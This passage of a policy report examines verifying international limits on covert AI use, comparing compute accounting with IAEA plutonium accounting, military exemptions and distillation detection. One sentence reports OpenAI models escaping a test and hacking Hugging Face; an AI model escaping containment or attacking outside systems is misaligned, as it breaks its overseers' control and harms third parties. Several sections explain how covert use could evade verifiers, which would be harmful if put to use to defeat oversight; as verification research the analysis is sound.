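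### When the record-holder is the suspect

Anthropic wanted to find the misuse and had all the records it needed to look for it. Under an agreement between states, however, the company or ministry that holds the records may be running the covert model itself, or may be under orders from the government that runs it. Many of the signals that exposed the distillers also exist only because the distillers were customers of another company.

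| Signal | Customer hiding from a company | Operator hiding from a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Thousands opened under false identities | Staff need no customer account |
| Payments | Shared payment methods link accounts | Nobody has to pay a bill |
| Network addresses | Reveal resellers and common equipment | Requests can come from inside the organisation |
| Timing and volume | Traffic rises and falls together | Still useful, but the operator keeps the log |
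| Content | The same prompts recur | Still useful, if the operator logs it truthfully |

Commitments and network taps could bind an unwilling operator to its records. They would preserve timing, volume and content, but could not supply payments or customer accounts that never existed. A verifier would have another possible source of evidence if the state ran its covert model on rented chips abroad, because the cloud provider would have its own records and might share them.

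Even a company willing to look for hidden use can find it only in the data it has kept. Anthropic reports that biology researchers linked to adversarial states have exploited the option under which it stores no customer data. It also found that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Those conversations were ordinary use when they took place, so no test of the traffic could have distinguished them. SenseTime had also used Claude to write its distillation software, which may be how Anthropic learned of the purchases.

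### Small and varied use

Distillation is unusually easy to notice because a developer needs many examples of the same skill. Strategic use of a covert model might need few requests, and they could all be different. Fifty analysts who each asked 40 questions a day would make 2,000 requests a day, about one for every 1,500 that Alibaba's campaign made at its peak. Their questions about an adversary's budget, a chemical process or a draft speech would not form a cluster.

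A willing company can sometimes find work of this kind. Anthropic identified about 35 separate research efforts in 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could also have had harmful uses. However, Anthropic had already linked the activity to the institutions and could read what they wrote. A verifier would start with neither advantage, and the institutions it had to check would be entitled to use permitted models.

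Covert use could also be large and varied. The 80,000 agents in the earlier illustration would produce an enormous amount of text, but they would be working on thousands of different tasks, so searching for repetition would be a poor way to find them. A verifier would do better to look for the chip time they used.

### Campaigns that nobody found

The published cases include only campaigns that a company both detected and traced to a developer. Nobody knows how many campaigns took place, so nobody can calculate the probability of detection. These cases also lean towards large campaigns. The smallest in Anthropic's February account is DeepSeek's, with 150,000 exchanges. In a November 2024 paper that Reuters reviewed, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University needed only about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to build a dataset for further training a Qwen model. Nothing suggests that they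 hid this, but a hidden project of that size would be about a thirtieth as large as DeepSeek's.

The overlap between the two lists of accused developers gives a rough estimate of how many are on neither. The US agencies named six developers and Anthropic named seven, with five on both lists, so eight have been named in total. The formula ecologists use to estimate animal populations from such overlaps gives 6 × 7 ÷ 5 = 8.4 developers, which would leave almost none undiscovered.

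But the formula assumes that the two lists are independent, and Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. A developer careful enough to stay off one list would also be more likely to stay off the other. Anthropic may even have missed a known developer. The agencies say that StepFun distilled several Claude models in late 2025 and early 2026, yet StepFun appears in neither of Anthropic's accounts. Anthropic may have known about the campaign and chosen not to publish, or learned of it from someone else.

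## Nuclear material accounting in large civilian plants

Unlike the AI companies that looked for distillation campaigns, inspectors of civilian nuclear plants know roughly how accurate their methods are, so they can calculate the chance that a loss of a given size would show up in a plant's accounts. In the largest plants, the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb has a low chance of showing up, because the error in measuring a year's lawful production is much larger than that amount.

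Reprocessing plants are among the hardest nuclear plants to account for. They chop up used ("spent") reactor fuel, dissolve it and separate out the plutonium, which makes up about 1% of the spent fuel. Fuel factories then mix the plutonium with uranium to make new fuel, called mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel. A state is allowed to do all this under IAEA inspection, but it could also use the separated plutonium in a weapon. The IAEA calls secretly taking material out of peaceful use *diversion*.

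### The material balance

The IAEA checks a plant much as an auditor checks a warehouse. The operator measures its stock, usually once a year, and keeps records of everything that enters or leaves in between. The 2022 safeguards glossary of the IAEA gives the calculation, called a *material balance*:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg, including measured waste. It should have 400 kg left. If the operator finds only 370 kg, 30 kg is unaccounted for.

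For countable items, such as complete fuel assemblies, the result should be zero, and inspectors investigate any other figure. A plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or powder will almost never get zero, because every measurement contains some error and some material sticks to the equipment. The result can even be negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium. Inspectors therefore check whether the difference from zero is larger than measurement error would explain.

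A state could divert plutonium without falsifying its accounts, hoping that inspectors will mistake the shortfall for measurement error. It could also falsify the accounts so that they balance, although some containers hold less than the records show. Inspectors look for false records by measuring a sample of the containers. Running a covert model alongside declared work resembles the first method, and running one in place of a declared model resembles the second.

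### Eight kilograms within a month

The IAEA measures losses against a *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kg, which allows for material wasted in making the explosive.

Detection also has to come early enough for other states to react before the material is in a weapon. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready would need one to three weeks to turn pure plutonium compounds into metal bomb parts, or one to three months if the plutonium were still inside spent fuel. The traditional goal is to detect an abrupt diversion of 8 kg of separated plutonium within a month, and a gradual one within a year of its start. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) reports that the agency's outside advisers recommended a detection probability of 90%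 to 95% and a false alarm rate below 5%.

### Error that grows with throughput

The IAEA expects a plutonium reprocessing plant to measure its material balance with a standard deviation of about 1%, so about two thirds of results should fall within 1% of the true value. The expected figure is 0.2% for uranium enrichment and as much as 25% for a waste store. If the percentage stays the same, a plant that handles ten times as much plutonium has ten times the error in kilograms, while the amount needed for a bomb remains 8 kg.

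Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed in 1990 what this meant for a plant reprocessing 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, sets out the rule Miller used, which follows from the two error rates:

1. If nothing is missing, the measured shortfall varies around zero. It exceeds 1.645 standard deviations only 5% of the time, so inspectors who want 5% false alarms set their alarm there.
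2. If a state has removed some plutonium, the measured shortfall varies around the amount removed. To set off the alarm 95% of the time, that amount must be another 1.645 standard deviations above the alarm level.

The two steps add up to 3.29 standard deviations:

smallest reliably detectable loss = 3.29 × relative error × plutonium handled between balances

Miller calculated that, with a 1% measurement error and one material balance a year, a state would have to take 246 kg, or about 31 significant quantities, to be detected reliably. A state that took only 8 kg would set off the alarm about 6% of the time, hardly more often than one that took nothing.

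Miller's inputs look reasonable. The 246 kg figure implies that the plant handles about 7,500 kg of plutonium a year, or 0.93% of the weight of the fuel. Shirley Johnson, who once headed the IAEA's safeguards project at Japan's Rokkasho plant, used a round 8,000 kg for a plant of the same size, which raises the 246 kg to 263 kg.

| Plutonium handled between balances | Standard deviation at 1% | Smallest reliably detectable loss | Significant quantities |
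|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kg | 1 kg | 3.3 kg | 0.4 |
| 1,000 kg | 10 kg | 33 kg | 4 |
| 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg | 33 |

The 1% error is more open to question. The IAEA set it in the 1970s from operating experience, though it still appears in the 2022 glossary. Johnson considered an error of 0.7% to 0.8% at Rokkasho, which would lower the detectable loss to between 184 and 211 kg. To detect a loss of 8 kg reliably with one balance a year, the plant would need an error of about 0.03%.

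Tolerating more false alarms does not help enough either. Lyman argued in 2005 that the public would accept more of them, as it had accepted stricter airport security after the September 2001 attacks. But even if half of all balances with no real loss raised an alarm, the smallest reliably detectable loss would still be 1.645 standard deviations, or 123 kg on Miller's figures. Lyman later warned, with Kuperman and Sokolow, that frequent false alarms also interrupt production and may lead operators to ignore the alarms or switch the system off.

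### Missing plutonium at Tokai and THORP

Real plants have had discrepancies of this size. At a MOX fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, which opened in 1988, plutonium powder collected in the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which the plant handled it. Engineers call this *hold-up*. The operator, PNC, and specialists from Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, built a system to measure it without opening the cabinets, but its measurements were uncertain by about 15%.

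By 1994 the factory could not account for about 69 kg of plutonium. Fifteen per cent of 69 kg is more than 10 kg, so even if all of it was hold-up, the IAEA could not exclude the loss of a significant quantity. The agency wanted PNC to cut the gloveboxes open and recover the powder. PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, an American advocacy group, made the discrepancy public. PNC then shut the factory, removed the old gloveboxes and installed new equipment at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996, more than two years after the public learned of the problem, PNC announced that less than 10 kg was still unaccounted for.

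The older reprocessing plant at Tokai had a larger discrepancy. In January 2003 Japan said the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than the incoming fuel should have contained, a gap of nearly 3%. A few months later Japan attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal casings of the fuel and 29 kg to radioactive decay. That left 59 kg unexplained, or about seven significant quantities. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, since plutonium in waste and casings is hard to measure.

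THORP, a British reprocessing plant at Sellafield, accidentally lost track of plutonium when a pipe feeding one of its two accounting tanks leaked. The leak released 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium, or nearly 24 significant quantities. Safeguards staff noticed a discrepancy in the accounts in March 2005, eight months after the leak began, and the plant confirmed the leak a month later. Several safety detectors had failed, so the discrepancy was the first warning, but it came far too late to meet a one-month detection goal.

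The delay was embarrassing because the operator, BNFL, had told an IAEA conference in 2001 that nearly real-time accounting was fully operational at THORP. Euratom, the European inspectorate, had co-signed that statement. After the leak, BNFL said the system was meant to produce overall balances, not to track material from day to day. Lyman found no sign that Euratom's inspectors, who could see the same accounts, had noticed the loss any sooner.

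Operators gave innocent explanations in all three cases. The time these explanations took is worrying for a verifier, because a diversion of the same size could have looked the same for months or years.

### More frequent balances and other checks

One remedy is to close the balance more often, so that less plutonium passes through the plant between balances. On Miller's figures, a week's production is about 144 kg, and the smallest reliably detectable loss falls to 4.7 kg. Miller concluded that weekly balances could reveal an abrupt diversion of 8 kg. But a large plant needs about a week to clean out its equipment and measure everything, so weekly balances would leave no time for production.

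*Near-real-time accounting* avoids the shutdown by estimating the plutonium in tanks and pipes while the plant runs. *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1* (2014) explains that the IAEA introduced it plant by plant at Tokai because standard accounting could not give high confidence of timely detection there. Its accuracy depends on the instruments. Kuperman and colleagues report that one system for measuring plutonium during processing at Rokkasho had a total uncertainty of 6%.

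Frequent balances are also less effective against slow diversion. If a state removed 8 kg over a year, or about 150 grams a week, no weekly balance would reveal it, so inspectors would have to add the weeks up. The smallest detectable yearly loss would be about 34 kg if the errors in the 52 balances were independent, because they would partly cancel, but it would return to 246 kg if they all came from one badly calibrated instrument. Real errors are a mixture of both kinds.

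Inspectors also monitor the process. *Solution monitoring* tracks the liquid in each tank, so inspectors can spot an unexplained drop or transfer even if the yearly balance looks normal. Seals show whether anyone has opened a tank, and cameras record spent fuel on its way into the plant. Kuperman and colleagues point out that cameras and seals cannot cover every pipe, valve and pump in a reprocessing plant.

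At some fuel factories, the operator files its production data in an electronic "mailbox" in near real time, and inspectors visit at random, on short notice, to compare the data with what they find. The operator must commit to its figures before it knows which ones the inspectors will test, much as a prover would under the replay and network-tap schemes.

In the 1990s, after finding undeclared nuclear activity in some of the states it inspected, the IAEA also began to examine each state's nuclear programme as a whole, rather than only single plants. A state that diverts plutonium still needs somewhere to turn it into metal, and inspectors may find that site even if they find nothing wrong in the plant's accounts. If the IAEA concludes that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, apart from exempt military uses such as submarine reactors, it may reduce its checks at some declared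 plants. Kuperman and colleagues object that this relies on inspectors finding every secret site and on nobody sending the plutonium to another country.

### Rokkasho

These methods face their hardest test at Rokkasho. The plant can reprocess 800 tonnes of fuel a year, and the IAEA, Japan and other countries spent years designing its safeguards. Johnson wrote in 2009 that a 1% error there would amount to 80 kg of plutonium, or ten significant quantities, so the IAEA needed added assurance from other measures. Inspectors could carry out many of these during random visits. In 2014 Kuperman and colleagues wrote that such measures were not yet in place. They also criticised a decision to have the IAEA share a laboratory with the operator, which could let the operator tamper with samples.

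Specialists who develop safeguards agree with much of this criticism. In *A dissolver diversion scenario illustrating the value of process monitoring*, Frey, Bakel and colleagues estimate that even the most optimistic near-real-time accounting would have a low probability of detecting an 8 kg loss at Rokkasho. They consider the accounting particularly weak at the start of the process, where the plant relies on reactor calculations to estimate how much plutonium the fuel contains. The IAEA acknowledges in its glossary that accounting can be unlikely to reveal a diversion when throughput is very large.

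People disagree about whether the other measures make up for this. *Solution Monitoring* (Burr, Coulter and colleagues, 2003) reports that many specialists think the right combination of accounting, monitoring, cameras and seals can safeguard a large plant effectively. The IAEA says that it offers credible assurance rather than certainty, and that the risk of early detection deters states. *Can Bulk Nuclear Fuel Facilities Be Effectively Safeguarded?* (Jones, 2020) concludes that such plants cannot be safeguarded effectively and that states without nuclear weapons should not have these plants.

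The critics have the stronger case on accounting alone, where anyone can repeat the arithmetic. Putting a probability on the combined system is much harder, and the IAEA itself calls deterrence essentially unquantifiable. Rokkasho has not settled the question either. It was due to open in 2016, but Japan's fuel recycling plan has stalled (Yamaguchi, 2026, *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*), so the debate still relies heavily on design figures and trial runs.

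Rokkasho is also a favourable case because Japan has generally cooperated, whereas an agreement on AI would have to work between rivals. The team that designed the plant's safeguards said the most important factor in their success was open and full cooperation between the IAEA, the state and the operator.

### Weighing plutonium and recording chip-hours

The same error arithmetic applies to computing. If compute accounting for the earlier example's fleet of 2 million chips had a standard deviation of 1%, as good as a reprocessing plant's, the smallest covert use that a verifier could detect with 95% probability and a 5% false-alarm rate would be 3.29 × 20,000, or about 66,000 chips. That many chips could run about 260,000 AI agents at the speeds assumed earlier. Detecting the covert use of 5,000 chips equally reliably would require a standard deviation below 0.08%.

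The chip-hour formulas are much less accurate than that because they depend on an assumed utilisation. A verifier could close the computing balance every hour without stopping any work, but an error in the assumed utilisation would bias every balance in the same direction, like a badly calibrated instrument at Rokkasho.

Nuclear inspectors have reduced this kind of uncertainty by collecting data. The IAEA has paired more than 30 years of its own measurements with the figures that states declared, and uses them to set accuracy targets for each measurement method. A computing verifier would need similar records of utilisation.

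The greatest difference is that plutonium remains available for measurement. PNC could open the gloveboxes at Tokai years later and recover the powder. At a closed MOX factory at Cadarache in France, the former operator had estimated that 8 kg of plutonium remained. Workers dismantling the factory in 2009 collected 22 kg and expected to find 39 kg in all. The accounts had been badly wrong, but they could be corrected because the plutonium was still there to measure.

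Unlike nuclear material, a chip-hour leaves no stock to measure, so the opening and closing stocks in the balance are both zero. Once the hour has passed, nobody can take the chip apart to learn which model it ran. The verifier can recount the chips themselves, because they are items, like fuel assemblies. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) proposes a hardware inventory modelled on the IAEA's lists of nuclear material, but she rates its feasibility as low until an international body has the power to require it. To know how the prover used the chips, the verifier would still need a trustworthy record made at the time, such as a meter reading or a commitment to the network traffic.

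One advantage of digital records over plutonium measurements is that they can be exact. If the prover committed to a complete record, a verifier could replay part of it years later and expect every bit to match, whereas two laboratories' measurements of the same plutonium will always differ slightly. But a gap in the record is permanent, even if the verifier later searches the data centre.

Detection deadlines are also harder to set for covert AI use. A state that diverts plutonium still needs weeks to make metal bomb parts, so the IAEA can aim to detect the loss within a month. A covert model's answer is usable as soon as the model produces it. There is also no fixed amount of computing equivalent to 8 kg of plutonium, because the same capacity supports more agents each year.

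## Government use and the limits of declaration

Nuclear inspectors can compare a plant's books with its plutonium because states have agreed on what the books must contain. States have not yet agreed on what they must declare about their AI. The nearest equivalents are laws that require AI companies to report on their own models. The rules for models used only inside a company are relevant here, because a state would use a covert model internally and never release it. These laws require much less than the full declaration of chips, models and records that Baker and colleagues propose, and they largely exclude work that governments want to keep secret.

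### Models that never leave the company

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. Each must also publish a report on every new model it deploys, but the bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company needs no report of its own.

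The state government learns a little more than the public. Each developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The office must keep the summaries confidential. The law does not require them to list the models in use, the chips that run them or the hours they run, so an official could learn that a company considers its internal models safe without learning how many it has.

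Developers must also report serious incidents within 15 days, including those that involve internal use. The threshold is high; loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. In the law's first year, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the episode and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. The high threshold probably explains the gap. OpenAI had opposed the law but then asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

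*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that SB 53 trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they hold most of the expertise, while public bodies check those disclosures. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The approach suits a regulator facing companies that mostly want to obey the law. A developer that violates SB 53 risks a civil penalty of at most $1 million per violation, which would not deter a state seeking a strategic advantage.

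Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer's duties begin when it places a model on the EU market, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts some internal use as doing so. Internal use counts if the company needs the model to provide a product or service to others, or if the use affects the rights of people in the EU. The law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that other internal use falls outside the rules. A company could dispute which category applies to a model that writes most of its software. The Commission's reading is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

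The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission could hear about a powerful model before its release. But the duty applies to models meant for the EU market, so a developer that planned only exempt internal use would not have to notify the Commission. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since 2 August 2026.

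Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, they give the EU's AI Office a report on each model it covers by the time the model reaches the market. In the report, the developer must describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including to build or test other models, and explain in general terms how its more advanced models may differ from its current ones. An official who read the report carefully might find signs of a stronger internal model. The developer must normally update the report on its most capable marketed models every six months, which is a long time if a covert model needs only weeks to do its work.

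Neither law requires a developer to account for everything its chips do, so a regulator could receive every document on time and still be unable to calculate how much chip use remains unexplained.

### What governments keep out

SB 53 excludes the lawful activity of the US federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. If a company ran a special model for a defence agency under a contract that forbade disclosure, California could not require the company to disclose its assessment of that model. Developers may also redact parts of their published documents for national security reasons, but must keep the full versions for five years. The European code lets a developer withhold parts of its report when national security laws require it, including non-European laws.

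SB 53 protects staff who tell California's Attorney General or a federal authority about dangers. That protection would be less useful if the federal government owned the covert model.

Article 2(3) of the EU Act contains a broader exclusion, for AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. A system that also serves civilian purposes is still covered by the Act for those purposes.

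The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is a closer model for an agreement between states because it is an international treaty. Under Article 3(2), a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. A later paragraph of the article excludes national defence altogether. Each government decides in the first instance what its own security interests include.

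Legislators had ordinary reasons for these exclusions and were not writing them with treaty verification in mind. A law on consumer safety or human rights is poorly suited to supervising an army. An agreement that limited the most capable models could not copy the exclusions so easily, because intelligence agencies and armed forces are the most likely users of a covert model.

### Exact commercial accounts and an exempt pool

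Suppose that an agreement lets each state keep some of its chips outside the checks for military and intelligence work. If *e* is the exempt share of the fleet and *r* is the unexplained remainder on the other chips,

unverified share = *e* + (1 − *e*) × *r*

With 5% of the fleet exempt and a 1% remainder on the rest, the unverified share is 5.95%. Perfect accounting for commercial work would reduce it only to 5%. For the fleet of 2 million chips in the earlier illustration, at four AI agents per chip, the figures are:

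| Exempt share | Exempt chips | Agents they could run | Unverified chips if the commercial remainder is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 5,000 | 20,000 | 24,950 |
| 1% | 20,000 | 80,000 | 39,800 |
| 5% | 100,000 | 400,000 | 119,000 |
| 20% | 400,000 | 1.6 million | 416,000 |

Once the exempt share is well above 1%, better meters and more replay of commercial requests hardly reduce the total. The verifier would gain more by shrinking the exempt pool or learning something about its contents.

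Public records are a poor guide to how large such a pool would be. US civilian agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, but these list projects rather than chip-hours, and the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to contribute. Even a complete list would be hard to convert into an amount of computing, since one project might use a single chip and another ten thousand.

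An exemption weakens verification even more if secret work shares chips with commercial work. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. If a verifier could not account for 3% of the cluster's chip-hours, the operator could say they went to classified work. That might be true, but the verifier would have no right to check. Compute accounting can produce evidence of a violation only if the exempt work has its own chips and the verifier knows which chips those are.

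### Uranium for submarines

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar exemption on paper for half a century. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, forbids most of its members to make nuclear weapons, but a submarine reactor is not a weapon. The standard safeguards agreement therefore lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military use. Paragraph 14 of that agreement sets the conditions:

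- The state tells the IAEA about the activity and undertakes not to use the material for nuclear explosives.
- The state and the IAEA agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, when inspection will stop. Inspection starts again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.
- The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material.
- The IAEA agrees to the timing, procedures and reporting. It does not approve the military activity or receive classified knowledge of it.

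The inspectors thus know how much material is exempt and what kind it is, but not what the navy does with it. Tariq Rauf, a longstanding critic of the exemption, calls the paragraph a loophole. Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, warns that current plans could remove several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium from inspection, some of it weapons-grade. The IAEA's significant quantity for weapons-grade uranium, roughly enough for one weapon, is 25 kg, so 1,000 kg would be enough for about 40. He is also concerned that inspectors would lose *continuity of knowledge*, the unbroken record of where material has been since they last measured it.

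Australia announced in September 2021 that it would acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines through AUKUS, its partnership with the United Kingdom and the United States. The IAEA (2023) confirmed that Article 14 of Australia's agreement with the agency allows such use, provided that the two make an arrangement for it. The three partners have given assurances that Australia will receive complete, welded power units whose fuel lasts for the life of the submarine. Australia has also promised not to enrich uranium, reprocess fuel or open the reactor cores. Rauf asks whether a later government could reverse those promises.

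The arrangement was still under negotiation in June 2026, nearly five years after the announcement. The partners told the IAEA's Board of Governors that talks had continued in Australia that March (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 11*, 2026). They promised that the agency would be able to confirm that Australia had not diverted declared material, had not misused declared facilities and had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Inspectors were already visiting sites and taking environmental samples. The Director General will send the finished arrangement to the Board for "appropriate action", which leaves open how much say the Board will have.

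Brazil is building its own submarine, which will use low-enriched uranium. According to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), Brazil opened talks in December 2021 under Article 13 of its agreement, which provides for "special procedures". A regional inspectorate that Brazil shares with Argentina also takes part. Rauf heard that these talks had made more early progress than Australia's, but wrote in February 2026 that IAEA member states still lacked a clear picture of either arrangement. In late 2025, South Korea became the third country to seek nuclear-powered submarines. It had earlier failed to report experiments with uranium enrichment and plutonium separation, which the IAEA called a matter of serious concern.

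The first arrangements will probably influence later ones, so states have argued about who sets the standard. Rauf says the AUKUS partners first claimed that their arrangement would set the standard for everyone, then retreated after opposition, notably from China, and said it would cover only their own programme. According to an InDepthNews article, Japan might also seek nuclear submarines.

An AI agreement could include a similar duty to report quantities, but the physical assurances would be harder to copy. To make a weapon from the fuel in a sealed reactor, Australia would have to cut the unit open and process the uranium, and it has promised not to have a plant that could do this. Inspectors can look for such a plant without learning anything about the submarine. A state with a covert model on exempt chips would not need another facility that inspectors could look for.

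The nuclear exemption also covers a known amount of material that may eventually return to inspection. When a submarine is retired, inspectors could in principle measure its spent fuel. If exempt chips returned to commercial service, inspectors would have nothing comparable to measure.

### Access that also exposes secrets

A verifier could avoid most of these problems if it could inspect military computing as closely as commercial computing. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman to explain why states seldom allow this. Access that lets a rival confirm a state is keeping its promises may also reveal weaknesses the rival could exploit in a later war. Coe and Vaynman find the problem worst when a state cannot monitor its rival from outside and when permitted and forbidden activities share a building, and covert AI use meets both conditions.

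Daley illustrates the difference with work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to tell from anything else, so satellites can count them. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who enters the plant to check what it is making may also learn commercial secrets. AI clusters fall between the two. Outsiders can see the building and estimate its power, but an inspector checking how its chips are used might learn how quickly the state could shift computing to an emergency, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

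One can put the bargaining problem simply. Let *m* be the least access that satisfies a verifier and *M* the most that the other side will allow. The two can agree only if

*m* ≤ *M*

In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, because seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three. The negotiators never closed that gap or several others, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one kind that needed intrusive inspection. An exemption for military AI could arise in the same way, with the activity that is hardest to check left out because the parties could not agree on how to check it.

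Better technology does not necessarily close the gap. If improved software lets a verifier detect violations from half as much data, *m* falls. But the same software may extract more secrets from each record, leading the inspected state to reduce *M* as well. Daley adds that the state has to consider what a rival might infer from stored data years later. Fear of such inferences makes states offer less data, which increases doubt about compliance and leads to demands for more access.

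Daley argues this mainly from history and does not measure the size of either effect. The article's main example, an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance, is also narrower than the problem of covert use. Training runs are large industrial events that outsiders can partly see. If access is a serious obstacle to verifying them, it should be a greater obstacle to verifying military inference, where a verifier would want to know which model answered an intelligence analyst's question.

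Baker and colleagues raise the related objection that verification itself, without restraints, could compromise sensitive information and concentrate power in whoever runs the checks. One of their safeguards is to require several parties to approve any enforcement carried out through the monitoring equipment.

### Deciding how much doubt to accept

The numbers three and seven were judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not seismic measurements. Daley uses Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that every standard of "adequate" verification is partly such a judgement. Instruments have measurable error rates, but no measurement shows whether a 30% chance of missing a violation is tolerable. A government may accept that risk if it wants an agreement, or cite it as a reason to refuse if it does not.

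The nuclear test-ban debate shows how both sides of an argument can use real technical doubts. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. Opponents of a ban stressed the conditions in which this would work best, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and what the state risked if caught. The science alone did not settle which standard to use in judging a ban.

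Negotiators on AI would have the same argument about exempt computing. One government might call a pool of 5,000 chips negligible beside a fleet of 2 million, while another might point out that the pool could run 20,000 agents. Both would accept these figures but disagree about what 20,000 agents could do if they ran on a model that no outsider had tested, and opinions will change as models improve.

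Daley suggests that states test possible checks together before they commit to treaty positions. They would agree on what a cheat might try, disclose who paid for the work, have independent teams repeat it and report the range of uncertainty. For sensitive tests, a jointly trusted panel could keep the methods confidential but publish its conclusions. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades on similar work before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty incorporated many of its ideas. AI is changing too fast for that timetable, so Daley wants short cycles of testing whose results the parties can revise. Joint tests would make it harder to exaggerate a technical doubt for political reasons, though a state that distrusted the panel could still reject its findings.

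### Checking, capping or counting exempt work

Negotiators have at least three ways to reduce the doubt about an exempt pool without opening it to ordinary inspection.

States could extend confidential checks to classified work. Secured computers would replay a sample of the work and release only whether it came from a permitted model. These checks would need a property Daley calls *filterability*, which means that the equipment itself separates the evidence of compliance from everything else and the inspected state can confirm what information the equipment released. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole system could withstand a state's intelligence service.

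Even yes-or-no answers reveal something if there are enough of them. One answer a day from each of 100 military clusters makes 36,500 a year. They would total less than five kilobytes, but they would show which clusters were often out of service and when activity changed. A verifier would learn with some confidence which models had done the sampled work. The verifier would also need meters or network taps at military sites to find unlogged work.

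A less intrusive version would check models only when they entered the pool, much as Australia's submarine reactors will arrive sealed. The secured computers would test each model against the agreed limit and record a commitment to its weights. The verifier would then know which models the state had approval to use, but would need later spot checks to detect whether it was using any others. Those checks would not have to disclose any requests or replies.

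A cap on exempt capacity would not require access to the exempt work. The verifier would count the exempt chips and apply full accounting to the rest. If the parties wanted no more than 1% of a 2-million-chip fleet (20,000 chips) to go unverified, and could hold the unverified commercial share to 0.75% (about 15,000), the cap would be about 5,000 chips. The verifier would learn the size of the exempt pool and probably its location, but nothing about the models inside. The cap would therefore limit how much a covert model could do, but would not show whether one exists.

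Armed forces would probably resist a cap that low, since it would restrict permitted military AI as well. The parties would also have to lower it as chips improved. Even a small pool may be dangerous if a few hundred chips are enough for a task such as finding flaws in a rival's networks.

States could instead declare quantities without content, as paragraph 14 requires for uranium. Each would report the number and types of its exempt chips, and perhaps how much electricity they used. Inspectors could check the count against chip sales records and meters outside the building. This is the easiest of the three options to accept, but a sudden increase could still show that a state was preparing for a crisis. Reporting yearly averages or rounded figures would help hide such increases but make the declarations less precise. If states rounded down to the nearest 10,000 chips, each could leave up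 to 9,999 unreported, enough for about 40,000 agents.

Declared figures for chips would also be less informative than those for uranium. An inspector who knows the quantity and enrichment of reactor fuel can estimate how many weapons it could make. The number and type of chips limit how many copies of a model can run at once, but an inspector could infer little from them about how capable the model is.
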